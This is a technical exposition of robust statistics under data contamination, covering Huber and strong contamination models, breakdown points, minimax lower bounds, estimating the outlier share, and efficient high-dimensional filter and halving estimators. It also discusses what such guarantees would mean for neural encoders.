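# Learning from data with an unknown share of outliers: the classical guarantees and how far they reach into neural representation learning

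## Contamination models, robustness and learned representations

A dataset is contaminated when some of its samples do not come from the distribution one wants to learn. A folder of dog photographs may contain some wolves and a few cartoons. A series of laboratory readings may include a day when the instrument was set wrongly, and text gathered from the web may include pages written to mislead models trained on them. The learner usually knows neither which samples are bad nor how many there are. Robust statistics studies how much one can still learn from such data.

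An inlier is a sample from the clean distribution, and an outlier is a sample from any other source, even if it looks ordinary. The contamination ratio ε is the fraction of samples that are outliers, and the inlier fraction is α = 1 − ε.

### Contamination models

A theorem about contaminated data must specify which outliers are allowed. Theorists usually do this by limiting what an imaginary adversary may change and what it knows when making the changes.

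In Huber contamination, each data point comes independently from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean distribution and Q is arbitrary. The adversary may choose Q knowing both P and the learning method, but must do so before the sample is drawn and can only add points.

Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects all n clean samples, removes up to εn of them and replaces them with arbitrary points. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, explains that this model is harsher than Huber's because the adversary can see the sample and delete from it. Deletion alone can destroy information. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe a distribution in which only one value has positive probability, ε, and that value is the mean. With clean data, the first value to appear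 twice is therefore the mean, but an adversary who replaces every copy of it removes the evidence that identifies it. Contamination in total variation lies between the two models. The adversary may change P itself, by both adding and deleting probability mass, as long as no event's probability changes by more than ε, but cannot see the sample.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that an adversary who sees the sample before corrupting it can always be imitated, to within a small error, by one who chooses a distribution, possibly at random, before the sample is drawn. The learner must collect a larger sample and keep only a random part of it. The larger sample is polynomial in the original size n (the bound grows as n⁴) and also depends on how many replacements the adversary has for each point. For example, suppose the data are fair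 coin tosses and the adversary may alter half of them. An adversary who sees the tosses can turn over those showing the rarer face, so the learner receives all heads or all tails, each about half the time. No single distribution fixed in advance gives that result, but an adversary who chooses at random between all heads and all tails before seeing the tosses can imitate it exactly.

Some of that added difficulty is unavoidable. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) shows that when testing whether a Gaussian has mean zero, the learner in some settings needs polynomially more samples against an adversary who sees the data than against one who doesn't. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) shows that on infinite domains, some classes of distributions can be learned when the adversary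 commits to the added points beforehand but not when the adversary chooses them after seeing the sample.

Computer scientists often call any adversary "oblivious" if it chooses its corruption before seeing the sample, which includes Huber's model. In regression the word has a narrower and much milder meaning. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines it for responses y = xᵀβ + z, where the corruption z is independent of the input x and equals zero with probability at least α. Given enough data, one can then recover β even when α is close to zero, because the true β fits a share α of the points exactly, while the error of any other candidate varies with x and is almost never exactly zero. If the adversary can see x, it can relabel half of the points so that a different β fits as many points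 as the true one, and no method can then tell which is the true β.

Label noise contaminates only the labels. It may be random, as when tired annotators click the wrong box, or adversarial, as when someone mislabels the images where a wrong label does the most damage. At the same ε, adversarial label noise is harsher than random noise, and strong contamination is harsher than either because the adversary can change inputs as well as labels. Huber contamination and label noise cannot be ranked this way, because a Huber adversary can add new kinds of inputs but, unlike label noise, leaves every clean pair intact.

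### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

Suppose a share 1 − ε of the data is clean and comes from the standard normal distribution N(0,1), whose mean and median are both 0, while the remaining share ε consists of outliers at a large positive value M. The mean of the mixture is then (1 − ε)·0 + εM = εM. Anyone who can choose M can make the mean as large as they like, however small ε > 0 is. For example, if one sample in a thousand is an outlier at M = 1,000,000, the mean is 1,000.

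The median, by contrast, does not depend on M. While ε is below one half, all the outliers lie above the median, so the half of the data below it consists entirely of inliers. If b is the median and Φ(b) is the share of N(0,1) that lies below b, then (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, so the median moves to the 0.5/(1 − ε) quantile of the clean distribution. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) derives this as the largest shift that Huber contamination can cause. A strong adversary can move the median somewhat further by deleting the leftmost inliers to make room for outliers on the right, which gives Φ(b) = 1/2 + ε.

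| ε | Mean, outliers at M = 100 (Huber) | Median, Huber contamination | Median, strong contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 0.49 | 49 | 2.06 | 2.33 |

The breakdown point of an estimator is the largest contamination ratio at which its error stays bounded. It is 0 for the mean and, in large samples, one half for the median. No estimator that shifts along with the data can have a breakdown point above one half, because outliers that make up more than half of the sample can form a shifted copy of the clean data that outnumbers the original.

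A bounded error can still be large. At ε = 0.49 the median has not broken down, but it can be two standard deviations from the truth, with only about 2% of the clean data beyond it. The worst-case error, which is the largest error the contamination model permits at a given ε, is therefore more informative than the breakdown point, and the median columns of the table show it. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, ask instead what share of a sample one has to change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. For the median of a large normal sample, replacing about 34% of the points can move it by one standard deviation. As the chosen amount grows without limit, the required share approaches the classical breakdown point.

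In practice ε is unknown, which causes two problems. First, some methods need ε as a setting. Huber's best-known estimator treats small residuals as the mean does and large ones as the median does, and the best cut-off between the two depends on ε. By the formula in Loh's notes, it is about 1.95 standard deviations for ε = 0.01 and 1.14 for ε = 0.1. Second, the error bar depends on ε. The median has no such setting, but without knowing ε its user cannot tell which row of the table applies, and so has an estimate without an error bar. Kamath thinks that not knowing ε matters little for estimating a mean, but this applies more to the first problem than to the second.

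### A short history

Astronomers had modelled their measurement errors as mixtures of normal distributions since the nineteenth century, and George Box brought the word "robustness" into statistics in 1953, but statisticians usually date the field from a 1960 paper by John Tukey. Tukey mixed N(0,1) with a little N(0,9), a normal distribution three times as wide, and compared two measures of spread. On clean data, the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation. According to Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, about 2 observations in 1,000 from the wider distribution are enough to make the mean absolute deviation the more efficient of the two (Tukey had printed 0.018 where the correct figure is 0.0018). Huber supplied the mixture model and the first general theory in 1964. Frank Hampel added the influence function, which measures the effect of an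 infinitesimal contamination, and the breakdown point, which Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace to his work of 1968 and 1971. David Donoho and Huber gave the breakdown point its finite-sample form in the early 1980s. Huber had helped promote it, but in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002) he calls uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% just as foolish as uncritical use of a method with one below 5%. For decades, every known method for data with many dimensions either took exponential time or lost accuracy as the dimension grew. In 2016, two groups of computer scientists published algorithms that run in polynomial time and largely avoid that loss, and most of the recent theory builds on their work.

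### Encoders and how they train

An encoder is a function that turns an input, such as an image with a hundred thousand pixel values, into a shorter list of numbers called the input's representation. In a deep network, the encoder is a stack of layers with millions or billions of adjustable parameters. People use its output to classify images, search a collection or feed another model. A representation is useful when a simple rule applied to it, often just a linear classifier, is enough for the task.

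The training loss measures how badly the network does on a sample, and training sets the parameters to make the average loss low. Stochastic gradient descent takes a small random batch of samples, computes the direction of parameter change that would raise each sample's loss fastest, averages those directions, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. It repeats this many thousands of times.

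Each step therefore depends on a mean. Under Huber contamination the expected gradient is (1 − ε)g_P + εg_Q, where g_P is the average gradient on clean samples and g_Q the average on outliers, so the network descends the loss on the mixture rather than the loss on the clean data. Unlike the sample mean discussed above, though, the usual loss for classifiers limits how strongly one sample can affect the network's output scores, so a single outlier cannot move them arbitrarily far in one step. It can still affect them again each time it is used in training. Samples that the network already fits well have almost no effect, so late in training a few mislabelled ones may account for much of the change in the network.

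In supervised training, each input comes with a label, and the loss compares the network's prediction with that label. In self-supervised training, the targets come from the data itself. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and an image encoder learns to give similar representations to two crops of the same photograph and different ones to crops of different photographs. Without human labels there is no label noise in the ordinary sense, but the data can still contain irrelevant or planted inputs. Training on images with captions is an intermediate case, since a caption that belongs to another image acts much like a wrong label.

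### What a guarantee for a representation would have to say

Kamath gives a guarantee for the median of one-dimensional normal data. Under strong contamination with ε below 1/3, the median's error is at most a constant times (1/√n + ε) with 95% probability. This guarantee specifies a clean distribution, an adversary, a range of ε and a measure of error. A guarantee for an encoder needs all four, and the measure of error is the first difficulty.

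The error of an estimated mean is its distance from the true mean, but an encoder has no unique target of this kind. Rotating all its representations in the same way changes their coordinates, yet a linear classifier trained on them can do exactly as well as before. Distance between parameters is therefore the wrong measure of an encoder's error. One alternative is to treat encoders that differ only by such changes as equivalent, which works well for linear models. Another is to measure how well a classifier can perform using the encoder's output. Let R(f) be the lowest error that a linear classifier can reach on clean data when its only input is the output of the encoder f. A guarantee could then read R(f̂) ≤ R(f₀) + g(ε, n), where f̂ is the encoder trained on contaminated data, f₀ is the one that the same procedure would have produced from clean data, and g is small when the contaminated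 share ε is small and the sample size n is large. The guarantee would have to hold for every contamination the model allows and for a stated family of later tasks, because an encoder that preserves the information needed for one task may lose information needed for another.

The breakdown point does not carry over directly to learned representations, because the definition in *Breakdown and Groups* assumes a space in which errors can grow without limit, and a classification error cannot exceed 100%. One has to choose a substitute, such as the share of outliers ε at which the representation becomes no more useful than random features.

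The training algorithm also limits how far the classical guarantees reach. A one-dimensional median can be computed exactly, so theorems about the median apply to what people compute in practice. The loss of a deep network has many minima, and which one gradient descent approaches depends on the random starting point, the step size and when training stops. A theorem about the best possible encoder may therefore have little bearing on the one that training produces. Even a true bound on average error would not rule out an attack that plants samples to change the network's behaviour only on inputs with a particular mark, because clean inputs hardly ever carry that mark.

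### Kinds of evidence

No theorem this strong covers the large networks in use, so arguments about their robustness have to draw on several kinds of evidence. A theorem covers every contamination its model allows, including ones nobody has thought of. But its assumptions about the clean data (such as normality or bounded variance) and the learner (often that it is linear) are far from the conditions of a deep network trained on photographs.

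In a controlled experiment, researchers take a dataset they regard as clean, corrupt a share ε of it, train the same network at several values of ε, and test it on clean data. Since they set ε themselves, they can attribute the loss of accuracy to the corruption. The result holds for the type of corruption they chose, often random label flips, which are easy to produce and much milder than the worst case.

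An attack experiment searches directly for the worst case. One successful attack shows that a training procedure can fail at the ε tested, and no number of experiments with random noise could rule out such a failure. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a stronger attack may succeed.

The other methods assume an amount and kind of contamination, which audits estimate for real datasets. Auditors typically have people check a random subset and then extrapolate to the whole dataset. An audit alone does not show how the bad samples affected any model. Its result also depends on a decision about what belongs in the dataset. For example, a cartoon of a dog is an outlier in a dataset for a wildlife camera but an inlier in one for image search.

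## Limits that no method can beat

Under Huber contamination with ε = 0.1, the median's worst-case error in estimating the mean of normal data is 0.14 standard deviations, and no method can guarantee a smaller error. The proof uses only two candidate values for the mean.

### The two-point argument

Suppose the learner has to determine whether the clean distribution is N(0,1) or N(δ,1). In each case, the adversary puts its outliers where the other distribution has the higher density. With the right amounts, both cases produce the same mixture, whose density at each point is (1 − ε) times the larger of the two normal densities. The learner then can't tell the cases apart from the samples, and any number it returns is at least δ/2 away from one of the two means.

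The adversary needs enough outliers to make up the difference between the two distributions. The total variation distance measures this difference as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Since clean data make up 1 − ε of the mixture and outliers make up ε, the construction works whenever the distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). For N(0,1) and N(δ,1), the distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives Φ(δ/2) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), so δ/2 is also the median's largest shift under Huber contamination. For ε = 0.1, the distance is 0.11 and δ is 0.28, so every method has an error of at least 0.14 in one of the two cases. With enough data, the median's error is at most 0.14 in both cases.

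Huber proved in 1964 that the median is optimal in this sense. Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*, state his result for estimators that shift by the same amount as the data, and Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, sketches a proof from two mirror-image mixtures. The restriction matters if the true mean is fixed in advance, because a method that always returns 0 is perfect when the mean is 0. The proof from two mixtures doesn't need the restriction, because the method must do well at both means. The median is optimal only for worst-case bias. On clean normal data it is about 64% as efficient as the mean, which Martin and Zamar consider too low for some applications.

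You couldn't pick out the outliers in this construction by inspecting points one at a time, because they look quite ordinary. When the true mean is 0 and ε = 0.1, they all lie to the right of 0.14, but about 82% of them are within two standard deviations of 0.

An adversary that can also delete probability mass does more damage, because it can move each of the two distributions halfway towards the other. It can therefore make two distributions a distance of 2ε apart indistinguishable, which forces an error of 0.25 at ε = 0.1. This error again equals the median's largest shift under that kind of contamination.

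More data does not help, because the two cases give every possible dataset the same probability at any sample size. In at least one case, the method is therefore wrong by δ/2 or more at least half the time. Statisticians use the term "asymptotic bias" for the error that remains with unlimited data.

### Many dimensions and Tukey's median

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, extended this to normal data in d dimensions with identity covariance. They proved that the minimax rate, which is the smallest worst-case error any method can guarantee up to constant factors, is √(d/n) + ε. The first term is the ordinary sampling error of estimating d numbers from n clean samples. The second comes from the two-point argument along a single direction, so it doesn't grow with d. The second term is larger once n exceeds d/ε².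 With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that threshold is a million samples, and collecting more data beyond it barely improves the guarantee.

Contamination leaves the rate unchanged if there are at most about √(nd) outliers. With n = 10,000 and d = 100, that is about 1,000 outliers, ignoring constants. Taking the median of each coordinate separately tolerates only about √n = 100 outliers, because the errors of the coordinates add up. At ε = 0.1, an adversary who places all outliers far out along the diagonal shifts every coordinate of the estimate by 0.14, which in 100 dimensions moves the estimate by a distance of 1.4.

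Tukey's median avoids this by taking all directions into account at once. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any hyperplane through it, counting points on the hyperplane as part of both sides. Tukey's median is the point with the greatest depth, which in one dimension is the ordinary median.

Outliers cannot move Tukey's median far. The mean of a normal distribution has depth 1/2, and after Huber contamination it still has depth at least (1 − ε)/2. Tukey's median of the contaminated data is at least as deep as that. Outliers can supply at most ε of its depth, so its depth within the clean distribution is at least 1/2 − ε/(1 − ε), and only points near the mean are that deep. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) turn this into an explicit bound in *When does the Tukey Median work?*. For normal data with identity covariance, the error is at most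 0.28 at ε = 0.1 in any number of dimensions, about twice the lower bound of 0.14.

The argument fails at ε = 1/3, where the remaining depth reaches zero and Tukey's median can break down. Suppose the clean data fill a ball evenly and the adversary puts a third of all the data at one distant point. That point has depth 1/3 and no other point is deeper, so it counts as a Tukey median. If the adversary can delete data as well as add it, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt show that the breakdown point for symmetric distributions falls to 1/4 in three or more dimensions. They also give a method with a breakdown point of 1/2, so the lower figures are specific to Tukey's median.

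The rate √(d/n) + ε needs two qualifications. First, the error is proportional to ε only when ε is small. Adrover and Ruiz (2025) point out in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* that the largest bias goes to infinity at the breakdown point. The one-dimensional median's bias is about 1.25ε for small ε, but 2.4ε at ε = 0.4. Second, the rate does not account for computing time. Diakonikolas and Kane note that computing Tukey's median is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

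### Weaker assumptions about the clean data

The ε term depends on knowing the shape of the clean distribution. Suppose we know only that its variance is at most 1, and 1% of the samples equal 10 while the rest equal 0. The samples could all be clean, because a distribution that gives 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise has a variance just below 1, and its mean is 0.1. Or the clean distribution could always give 0, so that its mean is 0 and the tens are contamination. Both explanations fit ε = 0.01 (in the first, the contaminating samples are drawn from the clean distribution too), so every method's estimate of the mean is off by at least 0.05 under one of them. For normal data, the corresponding lower bound is 0.013.

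If the variance is at most σ², a value that appears with probability ε can be as large as σ/√ε, which changes the mean by ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. For data in d dimensions whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, the unavoidable error is therefore of order σ√ε, and halving the error requires reducing ε to a quarter. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a method that achieves an error of this order. They also describe an intermediate case, in which the tails are as light as a normal distribution's but the shape is otherwise unknown, and the error is of order ε√log(1/ε).

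The better rate is also possible for some heavy-tailed distributions. Chen, Gao and Ren's guarantee for Tukey's median extends to elliptical distributions, whose density contours are ellipsoids around a common centre. These include the multivariate Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Its symmetry lets a method locate the centre from the bulk of the data, whereas a bound on the variance only loosely constrains how the bulk relates to the mean.

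### The barrier at one half

At ε = 1/2 the threshold ε/(1 − ε) equals 1, and total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the adversary can disguise any distribution as any other. If half of the data cluster around 0 and half around 1,000,000, either cluster may be the clean one, and any single estimate is wrong by at least 500,000 in one of the two cases. Moving the clusters further apart increases this error without limit.

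With more outliers there can be more clusters. If the inlier fraction is α = 1/5, the sample can consist of five equally large clusters, any of which could equally well be the clean data. A method that may return a short list of answers can still guarantee that one of them is good, but the sample doesn't determine which. The barrier also assumes that outliers are arbitrary and that the possible answers can lie far apart. If the true mean is known to lie between 0 and 1, any method that answers within that range is wrong by at most 1.

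### Whether the data reveal ε

All these bounds treat ε as known, but without further assumptions, no amount of data can determine it. Suppose a folder contains 90% dogs and 10% wolves, and half the dogs are terriers. The same photographs give an ε of 0.1 if the folder was meant for dogs and 0.55 if it was meant for terriers. In general, relabelling a share γ of the clean distribution as contamination raises ε to ε + γ(1 − ε).

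Even if we know the clean distribution exactly, we can't determine the share of outliers, ε, from the data, because outliers may resemble clean samples. Every mixture that is possible at one value of ε is therefore also possible at every larger value. For example, a sample that looks entirely clean is compatible with both ε = 0 and ε = 0.3. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* that a method can reach the rate √(d/n) + ε without knowing ε, but they prove that valid confidence sets must be far larger when ε is unknown.

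We can learn from the data only the smallest ε that explains them. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) studies a learner who has a separate clean sample as well as the contaminated one. If a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs accepts 50% of the clean sample but only 40% of the contaminated one, then, apart from sampling error, at least 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 20% of the contaminated data are outliers. Any such rule can be used, including a neural network, and the best rule gives the highest lower bound.

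This bound equals the true ε if the outlier distribution Q is irreducible with respect to the clean distribution P, meaning that Q is not a mixture containing a positive share of P. Equivalently, the ratio of Q's density to P's must get arbitrarily close to zero in regions where P has positive probability. If P is N(0,1) and Q is N(3,1), the condition holds because the ratio approaches zero far to the left. It fails if Q is N(0,9), the wide distribution in Tukey's 1960 example. The ratio is then never below 1/3, so a third of the outliers can be attributed to P. If the true ε is 0.30, the bound is therefore 0.20, even with unlimited data.

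Blanchard, Lee and Scott construct an estimate that, under irreducibility, converges to ε as both samples grow. They also obtain a lower confidence bound that holds for every P and Q, but prove that no useful upper bound holds this generally when P is continuous. The region that distinguishes outliers from inliers may be so small that no data point falls in it, so one can show that a dataset contains outliers but never that it contains none. For the same reason, no estimate of ε has a convergence rate that holds for all distributions.

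Irreducibility can also fail in practice. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a radiation detector that records gamma rays from a known source along with background radiation. Because the background covers all the energies that the source emits, standard methods attribute too much of the signal to the source. The paper shows that ε can be recovered without irreducibility if one knows the highest probability that a sample in some region is clean, perhaps because an expert can label that region.

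Sometimes the source of the samples provides information about ε. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, assume that each sample has its own known probability of corruption. For bounded data and for one-dimensional normal data, they prove that a learner loses at most a constant factor by discarding all samples whose corruption rate exceeds some threshold t and treating the rest alike. The squared error is then of order 1/N(t) + t², where N(t) is the number of samples kept. Given 10,000 samples with a corruption rate of 1% and a million with a rate of 20%, this formula gives a smaller error if the learner discards the million. For normal data in d dimensions, their upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d.

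### Neural networks

A lower bound of this kind applies to every learner, including a deep network of any size, because it depends only on which cases can be told apart using the data. The same argument works for classification. Suppose huskies make up 11% of the clean photographs in a dataset, all labeled "dog", and the adversary adds an equal number of husky photographs labeled "wolf". At ε = 0.1 it has just enough outliers to do this. The dataset would look the same if "wolf" were the correct label and the adversary had added the photographs labeled "dog". Any network trained on this dataset therefore misclassifies at least half of the huskies, or 5.5% of the clean data, in at least one of the two cases.

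A network can do better than this bound only by using information from outside the dataset, such as what it learned earlier from other photographs of huskies. This information changes the problem by ruling out one of the two clean distributions in advance.

The bound describes the worst an adversary could do, but the errors in a given dataset may be much less harmful. For example, outliers that fall evenly on both sides of the mean do not bias the median. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) study two classes whose labels contain random errors at unknown rates. They assume that the shares of wrong labels in the two classes add up to less than 1, and that neither clean class contains a hidden share of the other. Under these conditions the data determine both shares, and a classifier can approach the best possible accuracy without being given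 them. This holds even if 60% of the labels in one class are wrong, as long as fewer than 40% are wrong in the other.

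## Efficient algorithms when most of the data is clean

Tukey's median has an error of order ε in any number of dimensions, but computing it is NP-hard. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an equally accurate method that estimates the mean along many directions and combines the results, but the number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension d. Even if the number only doubled with each added dimension, 100 dimensions would require about 10³⁰ directions.

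The fast methods known before 2016 lost accuracy as d grew. The error of the coordinate-wise median, for example, grows with √d and can reach 14 standard deviations for ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) proves that the error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the samples, can also grow with √d.

Discarding distant points helps only a little. In d dimensions, a point drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction lies about √d from the mean, or 100 when d = 10,000, so one can safely discard only points well beyond that distance. If 10% of the data are outliers that all lie 100 from the true mean in the same direction, they are not discarded, and they shift the average of the data by 10.

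Measures of spread had the same problem. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) notes that the minimum volume ellipsoid, for example, is robust but hard to compute, and that the usual shortcuts work poorly in high dimensions. Kamath quotes a 1997 complaint by Huber, who wanted methods that could handle a regression with a data matrix of about 2,000 by 50 and thought this requirement ruled out all the recent proposals.

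### What the variance reveals

Suppose the inliers have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and a fraction ε = 0.1 of the data are outliers. To move the mean by 1 in a direction v, the outliers must lie on average 10 away along v, because 0.1 × 10 = 1. If they all lie exactly 10 away along v, the inliers' spread contributes 0.9 to the variance in that direction and the gap between the two groups contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9, so the variance rises from 1 to 9.9. In general, outliers that move the mean by δ add about δ²/ε to the variance in the direction of the shift.

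The same outliers can be hard to detect by distance alone. In 10,000 dimensions, an inlier's distance from the mean is about 100, give or take 0.7. An outlier that is 10 away from the mean along v but otherwise resembles an inlier has a distance of about 100.5. It stands out only along v, where it is ten standard deviations from the mean.

An algorithm can approximate v in polynomial time by computing the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the data vary most.

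The argument also works in reverse. If no direction has an unusually large variance, the sample mean must be close to the true mean. Suppose the largest variance in any direction is 1.1 and ε = 0.1. If the average outlier is a distance a from the average inlier, the variance along the line between them is at least 0.9 + 0.09a². This can't exceed 1.1, so a is at most 1.5 and the outliers have moved the mean by at most 0.15. Outliers scattered in random directions may remain in the data, but their effects on the mean largely cancel.

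### Stability

This calculation assumes that the inliers still have mean 0 and variance 1. Under strong contamination, the adversary can also delete inliers, which lets it hide a larger shift. For example, the 10% of a normal distribution farthest from the mean along v contributes 0.44 of the total variance of 1. An adversary can replace these points with outliers that all lie 2.1 from the original mean in the direction v. This moves the mean by 0.21 and leaves the variance slightly below 1. An adversary that can only add outliers could move the mean by only about 0.105 without raising the variance above 1.

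The theorems therefore need a condition that limits the effect of deletion. Diakonikolas and Kane call a clean sample S with true mean μ (ε, δ)-stable if two things hold for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that contains at least a share 1 − ε of S:

1. The average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is between −δ and δ.
2. The average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ is within δ²/ε of 1.

A sample is stable if deleting any ε share of it changes its mean and variance only slightly in every direction. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the inliers are stable and the covariance matrix of the contaminated data has no eigenvalue above 1 + λ, the mean of the contaminated data has an error of at most a constant times (δ + √(ελ)).

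The size of δ depends on the tails of the clean distribution. For normal data, deleting the top 10% along some direction moves the mean by 0.195, or 1.95ε. Deleting the top 1% moves it by 0.027, or 2.7ε. The multiple of ε grows like √log(1/ε), so δ is of order ε√log(1/ε). A sample of order d/ε² points is stable with high probability. If we know only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, δ is of order √ε, and a sample of order d/ε points is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

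### The filter

When some direction has too much variance, the algorithm has to remove outliers. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, introduced a method they call a filter. For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, a simplified version is:

```
Input: dataset T, contamination ratio ε
1. Discard points much farther than √d from the bulk of the data.
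2. Compute the mean m and the covariance matrix of T.
3. Find the largest eigenvalue, 1 + λ, and its eigenvector v.
4. If λ ≤ C · ε · log(1/ε), return m.
5. Otherwise find a threshold t such that far more points have
   |v·(x − m)| > t than clean normal data would allow.
6. Remove those points from T and go back to step 2.
```

Here C is an unspecified constant in the proof. In the example with outliers at a distance of 10, the first mean is 1 along v, so the outliers are 9 away from it. With t = 5, the filter removes all of them and about one inlier in 30,000. In the second round the variance is close to 1, and the filter returns a mean close to 0. An adversary can force more rounds by spreading the outliers over many directions. The proof's bound on the number of rounds is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors.

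The removal rule ensures that most of the removed points are outliers. In any direction, a fraction of at most 2exp(−s²/2) of clean normal data lies farther than s from the true mean, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. The filter removes the points beyond a threshold t only if they make up a fraction of at least 8exp(−s²/2) of the data, with a similar allowance. For small ε, at most about a quarter of the removed points can therefore be inliers. The threshold is t = s + 3√(ελ), where the added margin accounts for the small error in m.

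Such a threshold always exists when λ is large enough. If no threshold had too many points beyond it, nearly all the outliers would lie within a few multiples of √log(1/ε) of m. A share ε of the data at that distance can add only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance. If the excess variance is larger than that, some threshold must have too many points beyond it, which is why the stopping rule in step 4 has this form.

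The filter stops once the remaining outliers can no longer move the mean far, so it doesn't need to find all of them. Its final error is of order ε√log(1/ε), regardless of the dimension d. This guarantee holds when ε is below some small constant and the sample size is at least of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a randomised filter for when we know only a bound on the variance and so cannot compare the data with a normal tail. It gives each point the score (v·(x − m))², then sets all but the εn highest scores to zero. It removes each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. Among the εn highest-scoring points, one at distance 9 from m along v is therefore nine times as likely to be removed as one at distance 3. When the variance is well above its limit, stability implies that outliers account for at least half of the total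 score, so each round removes, on average, at least as many outliers as inliers.

An unlucky run could still remove too many inliers. Tracking the number of missing inliers plus the number of remaining outliers gives a bound on this risk. Under strong contamination, this count starts at 2εn. Its expected value never rises from one round to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so the probability that it ever exceeds 6εn is at most one third. With probability at least two thirds, therefore, enough inliers remain for the certificate to apply, and the final error is of order √ε, which matches, up to a constant factor, the lower bound for distributions with bounded variance. Each round removes at least the highest-scoring point, so the algorithm eventually stops. Diakonikolas and Kane report that it typically takes only a few rounds on real datasets with planted outliers.

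Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a second method, which weights the points instead of deleting them. It searches for weights, none much larger than 1/n, under which no direction has too much variance. The search uses convex programming and is slower than the filter, but it still runs in polynomial time.

Both methods only work if we know how much variance to expect. If the clean data are normal with an unknown covariance matrix, a large variance in one direction may come from the clean data itself. The same paper gives another filter for this case. A normal distribution's second moments determine its fourth moments, so the filter removes points that make the fourth moments too large. It needs a sample size of order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and with d = 1,000 the factor d² alone is a million.

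### Halving the dimension

Lai and colleagues independently found a different method in the same year. For normal data, it works as follows:

1. Give each point a weight that falls with its distance from the coordinate-wise median, so that very distant points have almost no influence.
2. Compute the weighted covariance matrix, and divide the space into the half of the directions with the most variance and the half with the least.
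3. In the low-variance half, use the weighted mean as the estimate.
4. In the high-variance half, repeat the procedure from step 1. When only one dimension is left, use the median.

After the weighting, the outliers can add at most order εd to the total variance over all d directions, an average of order ε per direction. In the low-variance half, the excess can't be much above this average. Outliers that add an excess variance λ of order ε can shift the mean by about √(ελ), which is also of order ε. Each halving therefore adds an error of order ε, and these errors are perpendicular, so their squares add up. There are about log₂ d rounds (about 14 for d = 10,000), so the total error is of order ε√log d.

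Keeping only the direction with the most variance would not work. The adversary could place a tenth of the outliers far away on both sides of the mean along one direction and use the rest to move the mean in a perpendicular direction. The first direction would then have the most variance. The filter handles this by removing the distant outliers and recomputing the covariance matrix.

| Method | Error for normal data, apart from sampling error | The same for ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants | Running time |
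|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | ε√d | 1 | Polynomial |
| Geometric median | ε√d | 1 | Polynomial |
| Tukey's median | ε | 0.01 | Exponential in d |
| Filter | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | Polynomial |
| Halving | ε√log d | 0.03 | Polynomial |

The halving method also works for distributions with bounded fourth moments. If the variance is the same in every direction, the error is then of order ε^(3/4)√log d, which is within a factor √log d of the best possible. Lai and colleagues report that their program took a couple of seconds on a laptop to estimate a mean from 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions.

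### The gap between possible and efficient

The filter's error is about √log(1/ε) times that of Tukey's median, a factor of roughly 2 at ε = 0.01 and 3 at ε = 0.0001. To find out whether a fast algorithm could avoid this factor, theorists have proved lower bounds for broad classes of algorithms.

The best known class is statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a bounded function and receives its average over the distribution, to within some tolerance, but never sees individual samples. For example, it can query the share of the data that lies more than 5 from the origin in a given direction. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, point out that many standard techniques can work from such answers, including spectral methods, moment methods and many forms of local search. One can prove a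 problem hard for this class without assuming any unproved conjecture about computation.

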